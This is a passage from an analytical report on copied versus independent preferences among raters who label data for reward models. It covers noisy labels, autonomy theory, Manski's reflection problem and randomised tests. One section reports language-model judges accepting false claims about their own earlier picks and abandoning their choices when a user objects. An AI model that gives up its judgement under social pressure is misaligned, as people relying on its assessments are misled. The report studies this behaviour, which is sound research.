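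To test whether the errors affect a language model's output, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the answer that each reward model scored highest. He then scored the selected answers with a reward model trained on clean labels. Their improvement over a random pick shrank as more labels were reversed, and disappeared at 50%. Yet each reward model's scores for its own picks rose as the number of answers grew, even when the model was trained on pure noise. This was inevitable, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer who watched only these scores would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

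Even when the model was trained on pure noise, its rankings correlated with response length (0.39). Weak labels may therefore let a bias the network already has affect its scores more.

The harm also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward signal nearly vanished in both networks, and DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm, and DeBERTa ranked 23% of test pairs differently.

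If raters with weak preferences are the most likely to copy, errors from copying would be concentrated in these close pairs. That result is surprising, so someone should repeat the experiment before relying on it. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns, but errors on clear pairs would probably do at least as much harm. A correct label on a clear pair soon has little effect on the scores, and at a gap of 2.20 it gives a push of only 0.1. Reversing that label gives a push of 0.9 in the wrong direction.

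Random reversals also don't simulate herding well, because they affect every kind of response equally, whereas people who follow a visible vote or a shared cue push labels in one direction. A developer therefore can't treat 16% or 33% as a safe limit for copied labels.

### Handing the job to model judges

A language model can replace the human rater, but its preferences may be no more settled. Wu ran a version of the swap on fifteen models, all released in 2025 or earlier, with 200 pairs each. Each model picked a response and explained why. Wu then replied as if it had picked the other one ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate.

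Nine models almost always corrected Wu, and accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Unlike the human participants, the models could see their earlier answers. When Wu had them answer the first round with only a letter and no explanation, four models became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still corrected him nearly every time, so not every model relies on its earlier explanation to reject the false claim.

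Open disagreement changed the models' choices much more often. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but told it that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with valid data, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Most of these models could identify what they had chosen but abandoned it after an objection. In that respect they resemble Chidi more than Ben, although a user's opinion could also count as evidence about which response is better.

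Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, adapted experiments from psychology to test whether models follow a majority. Every model they tested conformed to some degree, whether or not the majority was right. Models conformed more when they were less certain of their own answer and when the majority's answers sounded more natural. Models trained to follow instructions conformed less.

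Of the evidence here, the finding about uncertainty most directly supports the idea that people with a weak preference are more easily influenced by other people's choices, though it concerns machines answering questions of knowledge. Wu similarly reports that models accepted a false claim more readily when their first preference was weak. But he counted a preference as weak whenever the model had disagreed with the human label, and a model can disagree with a rater and still have a strong preference.

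Whether a model follows an earlier answer also depends on who is said to have given it. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, showed four models earlier answers to questions of reading comprehension, reasoning and moral judgement, and attributed those answers to friends, human experts or other language models. The models followed answers attributed to experts significantly more, even when those answers were wrong.

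These results don't show that a model judge will copy others' verdicts in ordinary use. A developer controls what the judge sees and can leave earlier verdicts, majority counts and objections out of each comparison, which is easier than stopping human raters from talking to one another. Social cues can then enter only through the responses being judged, for example when a response claims that experts support it.

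## What separates an imitated preference from a value judgement

Hiding earlier votes from raters stops them from copying one another during the task, but they have already copied their ideas of politeness, honesty and good writing from parents, teachers and colleagues, and they use these ideas when they label. If reward models should exclude copied preferences, far more labels are suspect than just those from raters who saw a vote count.

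A value judgement is a judgement that an option deserves to be chosen. The person making it can support it with reasons and would revise it in response to reasons. An imitated preference is one that a person copied from others. Someone can copy a preference and later find good reasons for it, so the same preference can fit both descriptions.

### What makes a preference one's own

Philosophers discuss this question as part of the theory of autonomy, or self-government. The simplest answer is that a preference is your own if you didn't get it from anybody else. People usually have this test in mind when they complain that someone is "just copying", but it isn't among the four main accounts of autonomy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002).

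Harry Frankfurt asked whether people want to be moved by the desires that move them, regardless of where those desires came from. Suppose one addict wishes he could resist a drug, while another has no objection to his addiction. On a strict version of Frankfurt's view, the second addict governs himself when he takes the drug and the first doesn't, even if neither could stop.

The approval may, however, have the same source as the desire. If a teacher gave a rater both a liking for formal answers and the belief that formality is a virtue, her approval of the liking proves little. Asking whether she also approves of her approval raises the same problem again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists this regress among the main objections to accounts like Frankfurt's.

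John Christman responds by looking at the person's history. Roughly, a preference is your own if you wouldn't reject it on learning how you acquired it, and nothing in that history has damaged your ability to reflect. A taste you picked up from a friend passes this test if you don't mind having acquired it that way, but views you were taught fail if your schooling left you unable to question them, however warmly you approve of them.

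Other philosophers ask whether a preference responds to reasons. The more demanding version of this test requires a person to be able to recognise a wide range of the reasons that really exist. The less demanding version requires the person to be able to evaluate a preference in light of their other beliefs, and adjust it, even if some of those beliefs are false. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, notes that under the demanding version, morally flawed values can indicate a lack of autonomy. A company that judged its raters by that version could end up dismissing people because it disagreed with them.

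A preference is also suspect if it comes from a lack of alternatives. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described such *adaptive preferences*, which adjust to what is available without the person noticing. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Similarly, a rater who has only used chatbots that write long answers may come to like long answers, although nobody recommended them to her.

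Adaptive preferences are a hard case for the other accounts too. The fox may sincerely approve of his dislike of grapes, but it is less clear whether he would reject its history. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes what people want from work and how far they stand up for themselves. Christman's test rules out influences that prevent reflection, but Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, considers it unclear whether the victims of oppression usually discussed in this debate have lost the ability to reflect. If they haven't, and they don't reject the history of their preferences, those preferences count as their own by that test.

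### Four raters who choose A

Suppose a user writes that her grandfather has dementia and keeps asking where his late wife is. Answer A advises her to comfort him and change the subject. Answer B advises her to tell him each time that his wife has died. Four raters choose A.

Elena knows nothing about dementia, but a specialist dementia nurse once told her that families should do what A suggests. Farid prefers B because he thinks it is wrong to keep the truth from a confused man. But his reviewer favours answers like A, and he needs the job. Grace copied A's approach from an older colleague when she started work in a care home, without thinking about it. She now argues that each reminder makes the man grieve again and that he can't retain the news anyway. She would reconsider if changing the subject turned out to distress patients more. Hugo sees nobody else's choice and picks A on a whim.

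The table applies the accounts to each rater's choice of A.

| Rater | Taken from nobody | Endorsed on reflection | History the rater accepts | Responds to reasons about the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena, defers to an expert | no | yes | yes | through the nurse |
| Farid, protects his job | no | only as a way to keep the job | doubtful | no |
| Grace, copied and now has reasons | no | yes | yes | yes |
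| Hugo, decided alone on a whim | yes | has no objection | has no objection | no |

The accounts disagree most about Grace and Hugo. The test of origin counts Hugo's choice as a value judgement but not Grace's, although hers is the clearest value judgement of the four. Hugo chose on a whim and might have picked B a minute later. Frankfurt's and Christman's tests don't clearly exclude him, because he doesn't have to disown a whim.

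Farid's case shows that these accounts address a slightly different question from the developer's. They are about whether an action is the person's own, and Farid's click may well be. He has weighed his options and decided that his income matters more than one label. He also responds to reasons, since he would choose B if his reviewer left. But his reasons for clicking on A have no bearing on whether A is the better answer. A person's choice is a value judgement about the answers only if the person is responding to reasons that do bear on which is better.

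Elena is harder to classify. She can give a reason for her choice, which is that the nurse knows more and recommended it, and she would revise it if she learned that the nurse was mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a person who follows advice relies on her own judgement that she should follow it. That makes the choice Elena's, but she may have no view on what makes A better.

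### Should copied preferences be left out?

A developer who wants to exclude copied preferences could argue as follows:

1. People who copy a preference don't form it on the merits of the answers.
2. A preference that someone didn't form on the merits is not a value judgement.
3. Reward models should learn only from value judgements.
4. So reward models should not learn from copied preferences.

Elena's case counts against the first premise. The nurse formed her view on the merits, and Elena has good reason to trust it. As in the cascade example, someone who wants to choose the better answer can have good reason to defer to someone else's judgement.

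Deference has limits, though, because the dementia question is partly factual and partly moral. A specialist nurse is likely to know whether each reminder causes fresh grief, but her training may not make her a better judge of whether sparing someone grief justifies keeping the truth from him. Even if it did, many people would feel that Elena was missing something if she called A right but couldn't say why. Her label is good evidence about the factual question and weaker evidence about the moral one, and a single click doesn't separate them.

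The second premise commits the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of rejecting a view because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of the evidence. Likewise, if Grace now holds her view for good reasons, it doesn't matter that she first adopted it without reflection.

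A defender might reply that Grace eventually formed her preference on the merits, when she thought it through, but that would make the first premise false, because she also copied it. The argument seems sound only if "form" changes meaning halfway through. If it means "first acquire", the second premise is false, and if it means "hold for reasons", the first one is.

The origin of a preference can still be a reason to doubt that it is a value judgement. Wu's participants sincerely explained choices they hadn't made, so Grace's arguments might only be explanations she has found for a habit. The important question is whether her choice depends on those arguments. If she learned that changing the subject made patients more anxious, would she switch to B or find a new argument for A? We can't tell from data that record only her choice.

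The third premise has two problems. First, many useful labels express taste. If people like short paragraphs, a developer has a reason to supply them, even if nobody believes they deserve to be chosen. Second, people learn nearly all their values from others. A child shares her toys because adults tell her to and praise her for it, years before she can explain why sharing is fair. Kanwal and Tran trace the defence of such training to Aristotle, who held that moral education should shape desire through habit. If a value judgement had to be free of imitation from the start, a reward model could learn about honesty and fairness only from people who had never been taught to be honest or fair.

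On this argument, a developer does have reason to be wary of Farid's label, because it doesn't match his judgement, and of Hugo's, because it doesn't reflect any judgement. But Hugo copied nobody, so a developer who excluded copied labels would keep his and discard Grace's.

### If all desire is copied

The French theorist René Girard took the point about social learning to its extreme, claiming that "human beings have no desire of their own". In his theory of *mimetic desire*, people want a thing because someone else, whom he called a model or mediator, wants it or seems to want it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Girard (1923—2015)* gives the example of Don Quixote, who becomes a knight errant in imitation of Amadis of Gaul, the hero of a romance. Amadis is too remote to become a rival, but people who copy someone in their own world may compete with that person for the same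 thing. Girard traced human violence to this rivalry. He treated hunger and thirst as appetites rather than desires, so his theory did not attribute them to imitation.

If Girard was right, no desire is a person's own when judged by its origin, so excluding imitated preferences would mean excluding every label that expresses a desire. Imitation also wouldn't help identify bad labels, because it would be equally present in the best and the worst.

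The main objection to Girard's theory is that it can explain any choice in hindsight. Landy, in *Deceit, Desire, and the Literature Professor*, a polemic against Girard's followers, imagines having one brother in a left-wing party and another in a right-wing one. Whichever party he joins, a follower of Girard can name a brother as his model. But the theory doesn't predict which brother he will copy, or explain why the other had no effect.

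An example from a sympathetic article in The New Atlantis has the same weakness. Ten toddlers in a room full of toys converge on a red fire truck after one girl shows an interest in it. She may have picked it up because her father is a firefighter. The desire could have been her own and the others copied it, or she could have been copying her father. If she had picked a toy unrelated to her father, a determined theorist could have looked for someone else she was copying.

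Landy also offers counterexamples to the theory. People with pica, an eating disorder, crave things such as paint or candle wax and usually hide it, so they are unlikely to have anyone to imitate. Children refuse Brussels sprouts however eagerly their parents eat them. A defender could classify these cravings and dislikes as matters of appetite, but each such exception makes the theory harder to test.

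The weaker claim that people *sometimes* want things because others do is easy to accept. Landy regards it as common knowledge and thinks it would be more useful to find out how often this happens. The weaker claim is reason enough to look for imitation in preference data, but we can't use it to estimate how many labels imitation has changed.

### Choosing whom to copy

Landy's two brothers raise the testable question of how people choose whom to imitate. One answer is that they copy those who seem to want the same things they do. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, give the example of ordering a meal in a country whose food you have never tried. If a friend who knows the food usually shares your tastes, you might order whatever the friend orders.

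An experiment tested this idea with 150 adults in an online game. Players moved around a grid collecting coloured gems, which were worth different numbers of points to different players. Before each turn, they watched simulated characters choose gems. One character had the same gem values as the player and another had different ones.

In the first test, 72 players knew what the gems were worth but couldn't see where they were, only which way each character had gone. On each of two levels, 63 of the 72 took a route closer to that of the character who shared their values. The game then introduced new gems without revealing what they were worth. Players still tended to follow the like-minded character, with 50 of the 72 doing so on one level and 55 on the next.

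Another 78 players had to choose between two unfamiliar characters. They had seen one make the same choices as the earlier like-minded character, and the other choose like the character with different values. On the first level, 52 followed the character who seemed to share their values. On the second, only 41 did, which is no better than chance. The researchers suggest that some players wanted to try the gem they had passed up before.

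Selective copying like this is evidence of the copier's values. Across the two levels with unfamiliar gems, players followed the like-minded character 73% of the time. If both sets of values were equally common, an observer who knew only whom a player had followed could guess that player's values with 73% accuracy. The copied choice is not evidence about the gems, because the player knew nothing about them.

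The experiment provides only limited evidence about real values. Players' "values" were point scores the researchers assigned, and 53 people mentioned choosing at random when explaining their strategy. Some players may also have followed the character they thought was more skilful, although the instructions said the characters were equally capable.

The result also depends on players being able to see two others and choose which one to copy. A Reddit reader who sees a vote total doesn't know whether the voters share her tastes, and a contractor with one reviewer has nobody else to copy. But if a rater copies a colleague because the two have agreed on most earlier comparisons, her label is probably a fair guess at what she would have chosen. If the colleague misread one of the answers, though, the mistake appears in two labels.

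### What the raters are there to do

How much imitation matters depends on why a company consults raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters can *extend* the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide *evidence*, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have *authority*, as a representative group with some right to decide how a system behaves.

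What designers should do when they disagree with raters depends on the raters' role. If raters merely extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule them whenever they like. If raters provide evidence, ignoring them would be irrational. If raters have authority, the designers have reason to comply even when unconvinced, as a losing party accepts a vote.

Coyne places InstructGPT in the first group because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He places Anthropic's early assistant in the second because its developers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. The second classification is less certain, because letting people decide what a word means could also give them authority.

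Coyne doesn't calculate what imitation would cost in each role, so the costs that follow are inferences from his distinctions.

When raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, their job is to copy the designers. Farid's label may be what the company wants if his reviewer applies its standard correctly. Copying does harm when raters follow a colleague who has misunderstood that standard. It can also hide a badly written guideline, because raters who would otherwise have disagreed about its meaning all give the same answer.

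Copying does more harm when raters provide evidence about facts. If eleven raters defer to one nurse who is right 90% of the time, their unanimous verdict is wrong 10% of the time. If the eleven judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong 7.8% of the time, even though each is a worse judge than the nurse. A company that can reach the nurse should ask her once, record that it did so, and ask the others for their own impressions.

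When raters provide evidence about a community's views, opinions they copied before the survey still count. If most people in a town dislike swearing because their neighbours do, they still dislike it, and a survey should record that. Grace's label counts in full, and so would that of someone who shared the local view without ever having thought about it. Copying during the survey, however, changes the labels without changing anyone's private preference. A developer who wants to know what a community thinks should therefore hide raters' votes from one another, but has no reason to remove opinions that people learned from one another beforehand.

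A label's authority depends less on whether the rater copied it than on whether the rater was free not to. A legislator may vote with a colleague whose judgement she trusts, and her vote still counts. Elena's label can count in the same way, but Farid's can't because it in effect gives his reviewer a second vote. Coyne argues that designers suppress the independence that authority requires when they select raters for agreement, calibrate them with worked examples and overrule them. Even voluntary copying can go too far, because a representative panel whose members all follow the same person no longer represents anyone else.

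Coyne recommends separate procedures for different qualities. Designers could decide on tone themselves, consult knowledgeable raters about medication doses, survey a community about offensive language, and let a representative panel settle how a system handles political controversy. The dementia question would need at least two of these, one to find out how reminders affect patients and another to decide whether kindness justifies concealment.

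Coyne also warns against claiming that raters have one role while using them in another. A company might train raters to apply its own standard and then present the result as the public's judgement. He compares this to laundering, because the company seems to have handed over responsibility that it has kept.

### From what people prefer to what is right

A reward model can imitate people even if those people never imitate one another. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) calls an alignment method *mimetic* if it imitates what people do, prefer or say about values, and *anchored* if it ties the machine's behaviour to values that matter in themselves, such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person. An anchored one would be honest except where moral philosophers widely accept lying,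 such as to a would-be murderer. "Anchored" here is unrelated to the anchoring of raters.

Kim and colleagues object that mimetic methods move from "is" to "ought". The fact that few people tell the truth doesn't imply that lying is ethical. More generally, a conclusion about what someone ought to do needs at least one premise about what is right or good. Their example of what can go wrong is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to repeat racist and misogynistic remarks after Twitter users sent it such messages.

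One could fill the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues reply that most people cheat a little, so a machine that imitated them would cheat too. They add that people don't want all the values they observe in others.

This reply is stronger against machines that copy behaviour than against reward models, because raters compare answers, and someone who sometimes lies can still mark the honest answer as better. But the gap between "is" and "ought" remains. If a thousand raters, each judging alone and for good reasons, prefer A, that is still only a fact about those raters. Removing every copied label would make the data on what raters prefer more accurate, but it wouldn't make their preference a reason to train a machine to give answer A.

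A developer could draw the missing premise from Coyne's three roles by claiming that designers are entitled to decide how their product behaves, that careful raters are reliable judges of what is good, or that a representative group has the right to decide. All three claims are disputable. Kim and colleagues mention that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny black men the vote. The decision would have been unjust even if every delegate had made up his own mind.

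One proposal is a hybrid, in which ethical principles set the standard and facts about people help to apply it. In some places, drivers join a busy road without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. Elsewhere the same manoeuvre is dangerous. The principle that one shouldn't endanger others is the same in both places, but what it requires depends on local custom.

Imitation also doesn't undermine a value judgement when it follows a custom of this kind. Drivers may have joined the road this way at first only because others did, but now that everyone expects it, the expectation is a good reason to continue. Much of politeness works similarly. A rater who is asked whether a greeting is too familiar has to know how other people use it, so checking what they think is part of judging the greeting on its merits.

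## Whether data can tell imitation from judgement

Suppose 80% of raters' labels on some kind of comparison favour answer A, and a developer wants to know how many of those raters would have chosen A without seeing others' choices. She can't work this out from the labels alone, and collecting a million more in the same way wouldn't help.

Economists face this difficulty whenever members of a group behave alike. Manski called it the *reflection problem* in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), and explained the name in a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006). A person and their image in a mirror move at almost the same time. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell from the movements whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. They would need to learn some optics, because watching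 for longer wouldn't settle the question.

### The same averages from different causes

A team of raters may choose alike because they influence one another, because they have similar traits, or because they work under the same conditions, such as a shared guideline. Raters who influence one another may be responding to what their colleagues choose, which is what this report means by imitation, or to what their colleagues are like.

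Manski's linear model puts all of this into one equation:

$$y = \alpha + \beta\,\bar{y} + \gamma\,\bar{z} + \delta x + \eta z + u$$

Let $y$ be the share of comparisons on which a rater picks the more cautious answer, and $\bar{y}$ the average of that share in her team. The strength of imitation is $\beta$. Let $z$ be 1 if she is a nurse and 0 if not, and let $\eta$ be the effect of being a nurse on her own choices. The share of nurses in the team is $\bar{z}$, and $\gamma$ is the effect of working among nurses other than through their labels, perhaps because they talk about accidents over lunch. The surroundings, such as how strongly the guideline stresses safety, are $x$, and $\delta$ is their effect. The baseline is $\alpha$, and $u$ is everything unrecorded about the rater.

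The trouble is that $\bar{y}$ depends on the other terms. If $u$ averages out to zero within each team, taking the team average of both sides and solving for $\bar{y}$ gives

$$\bar{y} = \frac{\alpha + (\gamma+\eta)\,\bar{z} + \delta x}{1-\beta}$$

So anyone who knows the share of nurses and the guideline can already work out the team's average choice, which adds no new information. Putting this back into the first equation gives the version a researcher can estimate:

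$$y = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + \frac{\gamma+\beta\eta}{1-\beta}\,\bar{z} + \frac{\delta}{1-\beta}\,x + \eta z + u$$

Suppose she finds that nurses pick the cautious answer 20 percentage points more often than their teammates, so $\eta = 0.2$. She also finds that raters of either kind pick it 20 points more often in a team made up almost entirely of nurses than in a team with almost none, so the coefficient on $\bar{z}$ is 0.2 as well. This would happen if raters imitated each other with $\beta = 0.5$ and lunchtime talk had no effect, or if nobody imitated anyone and lunchtime talk had an effect of $\gamma = 0.2$. Both explanations fit the data equally well, however many teams she studies.

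Imitation and independent judgement differ in how far ratings move when the guidelines change. If a new guideline directly moves each rater 10 points towards caution, the average moves by 10 points when nobody imitates. With $\beta = 0.5$, it moves by 20, because raters also respond to the change in one another's choices.

Raters may also share a trait that nobody recorded, such as a cautious temperament that drew them to the same employer. If teams with more nurses are also more cautious, the coefficient on $\bar{z}$ can be positive even if raters don't influence each other. Assigning people to teams at random prevents like-minded people from grouping together, but teammates will still share a guideline and a supervisor.

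All this assumes that the researcher knows whom each person looks to. Manski (1991), the working-paper version of the article, gives an example in which she knows students' ability and ethnicity but not whom they look to. If she assumes that students look to others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will fit the theory that students mirror their group and that ability has no direct effect. If she assumes that they look to everyone of the same ethnicity, the same data will fit the theory that the group has no influence. So nobody can measure imitation in preference data without knowing whose choices each rater could see.

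### One majority, two explanations

The 80% majority for A could arise if 80% of raters privately prefer A and nobody copies. It could also arise as in the earlier copying example, where 60% prefer A, the screen shows A ahead, and half of all raters choose whichever option is ahead.

A developer can still narrow down the possibilities. If a share $k$ of raters copy a display that favours A, and copiers have the same tastes as everyone else, the share $p$ who privately prefer A is

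$$p = \frac{0.8-k}{1-k}$$

With no limit on copying, $p$ could be anything from 0 to 80%. If she assumes that at most half of raters copy, it lies between 60% and 80%, and if at most a quarter do, between 73% and 80%. Manski recommends reporting ranges like these, starting with the one that follows from the weakest assumptions. His "law of decreasing credibility" states that stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that deserve less trust.

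Comparing many pairs doesn't distinguish imitation from independent judgement either. In the earlier example where half of the later raters copy the first rater's choice, 80% of later labels favour A on the pairs where the first rater chose A, and 30% do on the rest. Independent raters would produce the same pattern of later labels if 80% of them preferred A on six pairs in ten and 30% preferred it on the other four.

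If the records show which label came first, that label can help reveal copying. With copying, its correlation with each later label is 0.5 and the later labels' correlation with one another is 0.25, whereas without copying all the correlations are 0.25. But a project that always had its best rater label first might produce a similar pattern without any copying, because a skilled rater's choices predict the other raters' choices better than those predict one another.

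### Randomising what raters see

A more reliable approach is to change the display and leave everything else alone. A developer could randomly show some raters no earlier votes, others a majority for A, and others a majority for B. The two worlds then come apart:

| Display | 80% prefer A, nobody copies | 60% prefer A, half copy |
|---|---|---|
| no votes | 80% | 60% |
| A ahead | 80% | 80% |
| B ahead | 80% | 30% |

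In the copying world, the 50-point gap between the last two rows equals the share of raters who copy. But when A is ahead, 60% of the half who copy it would have chosen A anyway, so the display changes only 20% of labels, and the results don't show which ones.

The test doesn't have to be large unless the effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each arm needs about

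$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3}{(0.7-0.6)^2} \approx 350$$

independent labels. A fall from 60% to 30% would need only about 40 per arm, and a rise from 60% to 65% nearly 1,500.

These labels have to be independent. If each rater judges 50 pairs under one display, and those 50 labels carry only as much information as 8.5 independent ones, as in the van-driving example, the developer would need about 42 raters and 2,100 labels per arm. She could use fewer if she showed every rater all three displays on different pairs, because a rater's general preference for long answers, for example, would then affect all three arms equally.

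A researcher testing for imitation can show raters real earlier votes instead of inventing them. If ten people have already labelled a pair of responses and split six to four, she can truthfully tell one group of new raters that three earlier raters chose A and another group that three chose B. The selection would be misleading, so she should explain it to them afterwards.

No published experiment seems to have randomised earlier votes in this way for people labelling reward-model data. Eickhoff's experiment with invented vote tallies comes close, but his workers judged whether documents were relevant to a search.

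Finding no average shift wouldn't prove that raters ignore the votes. If 10% of raters follow the displayed votes, another 10% go against them and the rest ignore them, A gets 58% of the labels when it is ahead, almost the same as the 60% it gets when no votes are shown.

And a clear shift wouldn't show why choices had changed. Raters like Ben may have treated the votes as evidence, and raters like Chidi may have wanted to fit in or earn a bonus. Others may have been anchored. Some may have looked again at the popular answer, noticed a merit they had missed, and so reached a better judgement of their own.

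### Why a choice moved

In the 2004 experiment that measured beliefs as well as choices, Çelen and Kariv gave participants a private clue that could take any value on a scale, but let them choose between only two actions.

Researchers can ask participants, before they see a clue of this kind, how strong it would have to be to change their choice. Suppose clues run from −10 to 10, with high numbers favouring A. After watching several people choose A, one participant says she will choose A if her clue is above −4. Another says he will choose A whatever his clue is. If both then see a clue of 3, both choose A. She has joined the crowd, but a clue below −4 would have led her to choose B. He is in a cascade, because no clue would have changed his choice.

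A developer could test for imitation by putting a factual error in the popular answer and seeing which raters still choose it. Raters who choose the other answer were still judging the answers. Those who choose the flawed one may be following the votes regardless of quality, or may have missed the error, so the test needs a comparison group that sees the error but no votes.

In a later experiment, Çelen, Kariv and Schotter let participants learn either from a predecessor's action or from the predecessor's advice. In theory the two were equally informative, but participants were more willing to follow the advice. Influence therefore depends on more than the information people receive. If raters behave similarly, a reviewer's comment could sway them more than an equally informative vote count.

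*Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* (Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues, 2014) separated two reasons for copying a peer, learning from the peer's choice and wanting what the peer has. The researchers worked with a Brazilian brokerage, which phoned 150 pairs of clients who were friends or relatives and offered them a new investment. The minimum stake was 2,000 reais, over $1,000 at the time and about half the typical investor's monthly income. A lottery decided whether each client who wanted to buy could do so.

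The brokerage called one member of each pair first. If that person asked to buy, chance determined what the second person heard:

| What the second investor heard | Investors | Asked to buy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about the peer | 26 | 42% |
| peer wanted it but lost the lottery | 24 | 71% |
| peer wanted it and got it | 28 | 93% |

The first two groups differed only in whether they knew that the peer had wanted the investment, so the rise from 42% to 71% measures learning from the peer's choice. The further rise to 93% measures the effect of the peer owning it, which may have occurred because friends could follow the investment together or didn't want to fall behind.

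The groups were small, and the p-values for the two increases were 0.043 and 0.044, so one investor deciding differently could have moved either above the usual 0.05 threshold. The effect of ownership also couldn't have been larger than 29 percentage points, since 71% were already buying without it. These figures are therefore a poor guide to which motive is stronger.

The experiment also gives a rare measure of how far shared traits make friends act alike. Among second investors who had heard nothing about their peer, 42% asked to buy if the peer had wanted the investment and 39% if the peer had declined, so friends' choices in this group were barely related.

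In a follow-up survey, investors reported a higher opinion of the investment after hearing that their peer had wanted it. Learning also had the largest effect when the first investor knew a lot about finance and the second knew little, as expected if people treated the choice as evidence. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that the survey asked directly about the motives being studied, so investors may have given the answers they thought the brokerage wanted.

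A rater doesn't own the response she picks, so the second motive has no exact equivalent in labelling. The method still applies, because it keeps the information the same and changes the consequences of the choice. A developer could show all raters the same majority vote, pay half of them for matching it, and promise the rest that nobody will compare their labels with anyone else's. Any difference between the halves would come from the reward for agreeing. If the unpaid half still agreed with the majority more often than raters who saw no votes, learning or anchoring would be the likelier explanation. Telling another group that the votes were random would help to separate those two.

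### Does the influence last?

If a rater gives the popular answer only while the votes are on the screen, she probably hasn't changed her mind. Several experiments have therefore tested people again later.

*Following the crowd* (Edelson, Sharot and colleagues, 2011) studied memory rather than preference. Participants strongly tended to adopt other people's false recollections. The team later told them the answers they had seen were worthless, then retested them to see which errors remained.

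*Social Conformity in Autism* reports a later experiment with a similar series of three tests, in which some of the false answers supposedly came from other people and some from a computer. The errors that remained after the team had removed the influence were:

| Participants | Trials with people's answers | Trials with a computer's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 22 autistic | 28.1% | 22.5% |
| 22 non-autistic | 27.0% | 19.2% |

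People also forget things on their own, so the false answers didn't cause all these errors. In the non-autistic group, lasting errors were about 70% as common after a computer's answers as after people's answers, so most of them don't seem to have depended on the answers coming from people. The difference, about 8 points, is better evidence of a lasting social influence. It was statistically significant in the non-autistic group but not in the autistic group.

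A group's influence could last for a different length of time on preferences than on memory, because preferences, unlike memories, may not have a right answer that people can recover once they stop trusting the crowd. In a 2014 experiment, Huang, Kendrick and Yu had people rate the attractiveness of faces, told them how a group had rated them, and had them rate the faces again after one day, three days, a week or three months. They concluded that the group's influence lasted no more than three days.

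That is long enough to rule out purely public agreement, but too short for a lasting change of taste. However, *The neuroscience of social conformity*, a 2015 review, describes a study in which brain activity during disagreement with a group predicted changes in preference several months later. The two findings are compatible, because a few people could change their tastes for months, and a brain signal could help to identify them, even if the average effect had disappeared within a week.

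Brain scans might also seem able to distinguish sincere agreement from pretence. *Following the Crowd*, an Association for Psychological Science press release about a 2011 study by Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell, links taking on other people's opinions to activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens. These regions also respond to food and money, which suggests that the opinions had changed how much people valued what they were judging.

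Activity in a brain region that responds to rewards is weaker evidence about judgement. Expecting approval can be rewarding too, so the activity could reflect pleasure at fitting in. Even if participants did come to value something more, they might not have thought it deserved to be valued. For example, a smoker's brain can respond strongly to a cigarette he wishes he didn't want.

### Testing raters who compare responses

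Some of these methods would be easy to use in a labelling project. A developer can record each rater's private label before showing them the votes or a machine's suggestion. Unlike the three-arm test, this shows which raters changed their labels.

A developer who tests for imitation by showing raters the majority vote and asking them to label the same pairs again also needs a control group that labels the pairs twice without seeing any votes. Suppose raters have only a weak preference and choose A 75% of the time, independently on each occasion. Of those who choose B the first time, 75% will choose A the second time even if nobody shows them any votes. Without the control group, a developer who showed an A majority to everyone who had picked B could easily mistake these switches for imitation.

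Having raters judge the same pairs some weeks later, with the votes hidden, would show whether the change had lasted, but they might just remember their last answers. New pairs avoid this problem. If the votes in the first session always favoured answers with bullet points, a rater who has acquired a taste for bullet points should also choose them in pairs she has never seen. A rater who was only following the votes shouldn't, unless she has concluded that the company wants bullet points. A group that saw no votes in the first session would again provide the comparison.

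The developer could also test whether a rater's stated reason affects her choice. If the rater says she picked the longer answer because it covers an important exception, the developer can show her a pair in which only the shorter answer covers the exception. If she still picks the longer answer, her stated reason probably had little effect on her choice. This test is harder to fake than an explanation, but each reason requires a new pair.

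Outsiders can't run any of these tests on a finished dataset, but they could check for some traces of copying if developers released each rater's labels separately. The most useful additions would be an anonymous ID for each rater, the time of each label, and a record of what was on the screen. Without that record, outsiders still wouldn't know whom each rater looks to.

### What rater identities reveal

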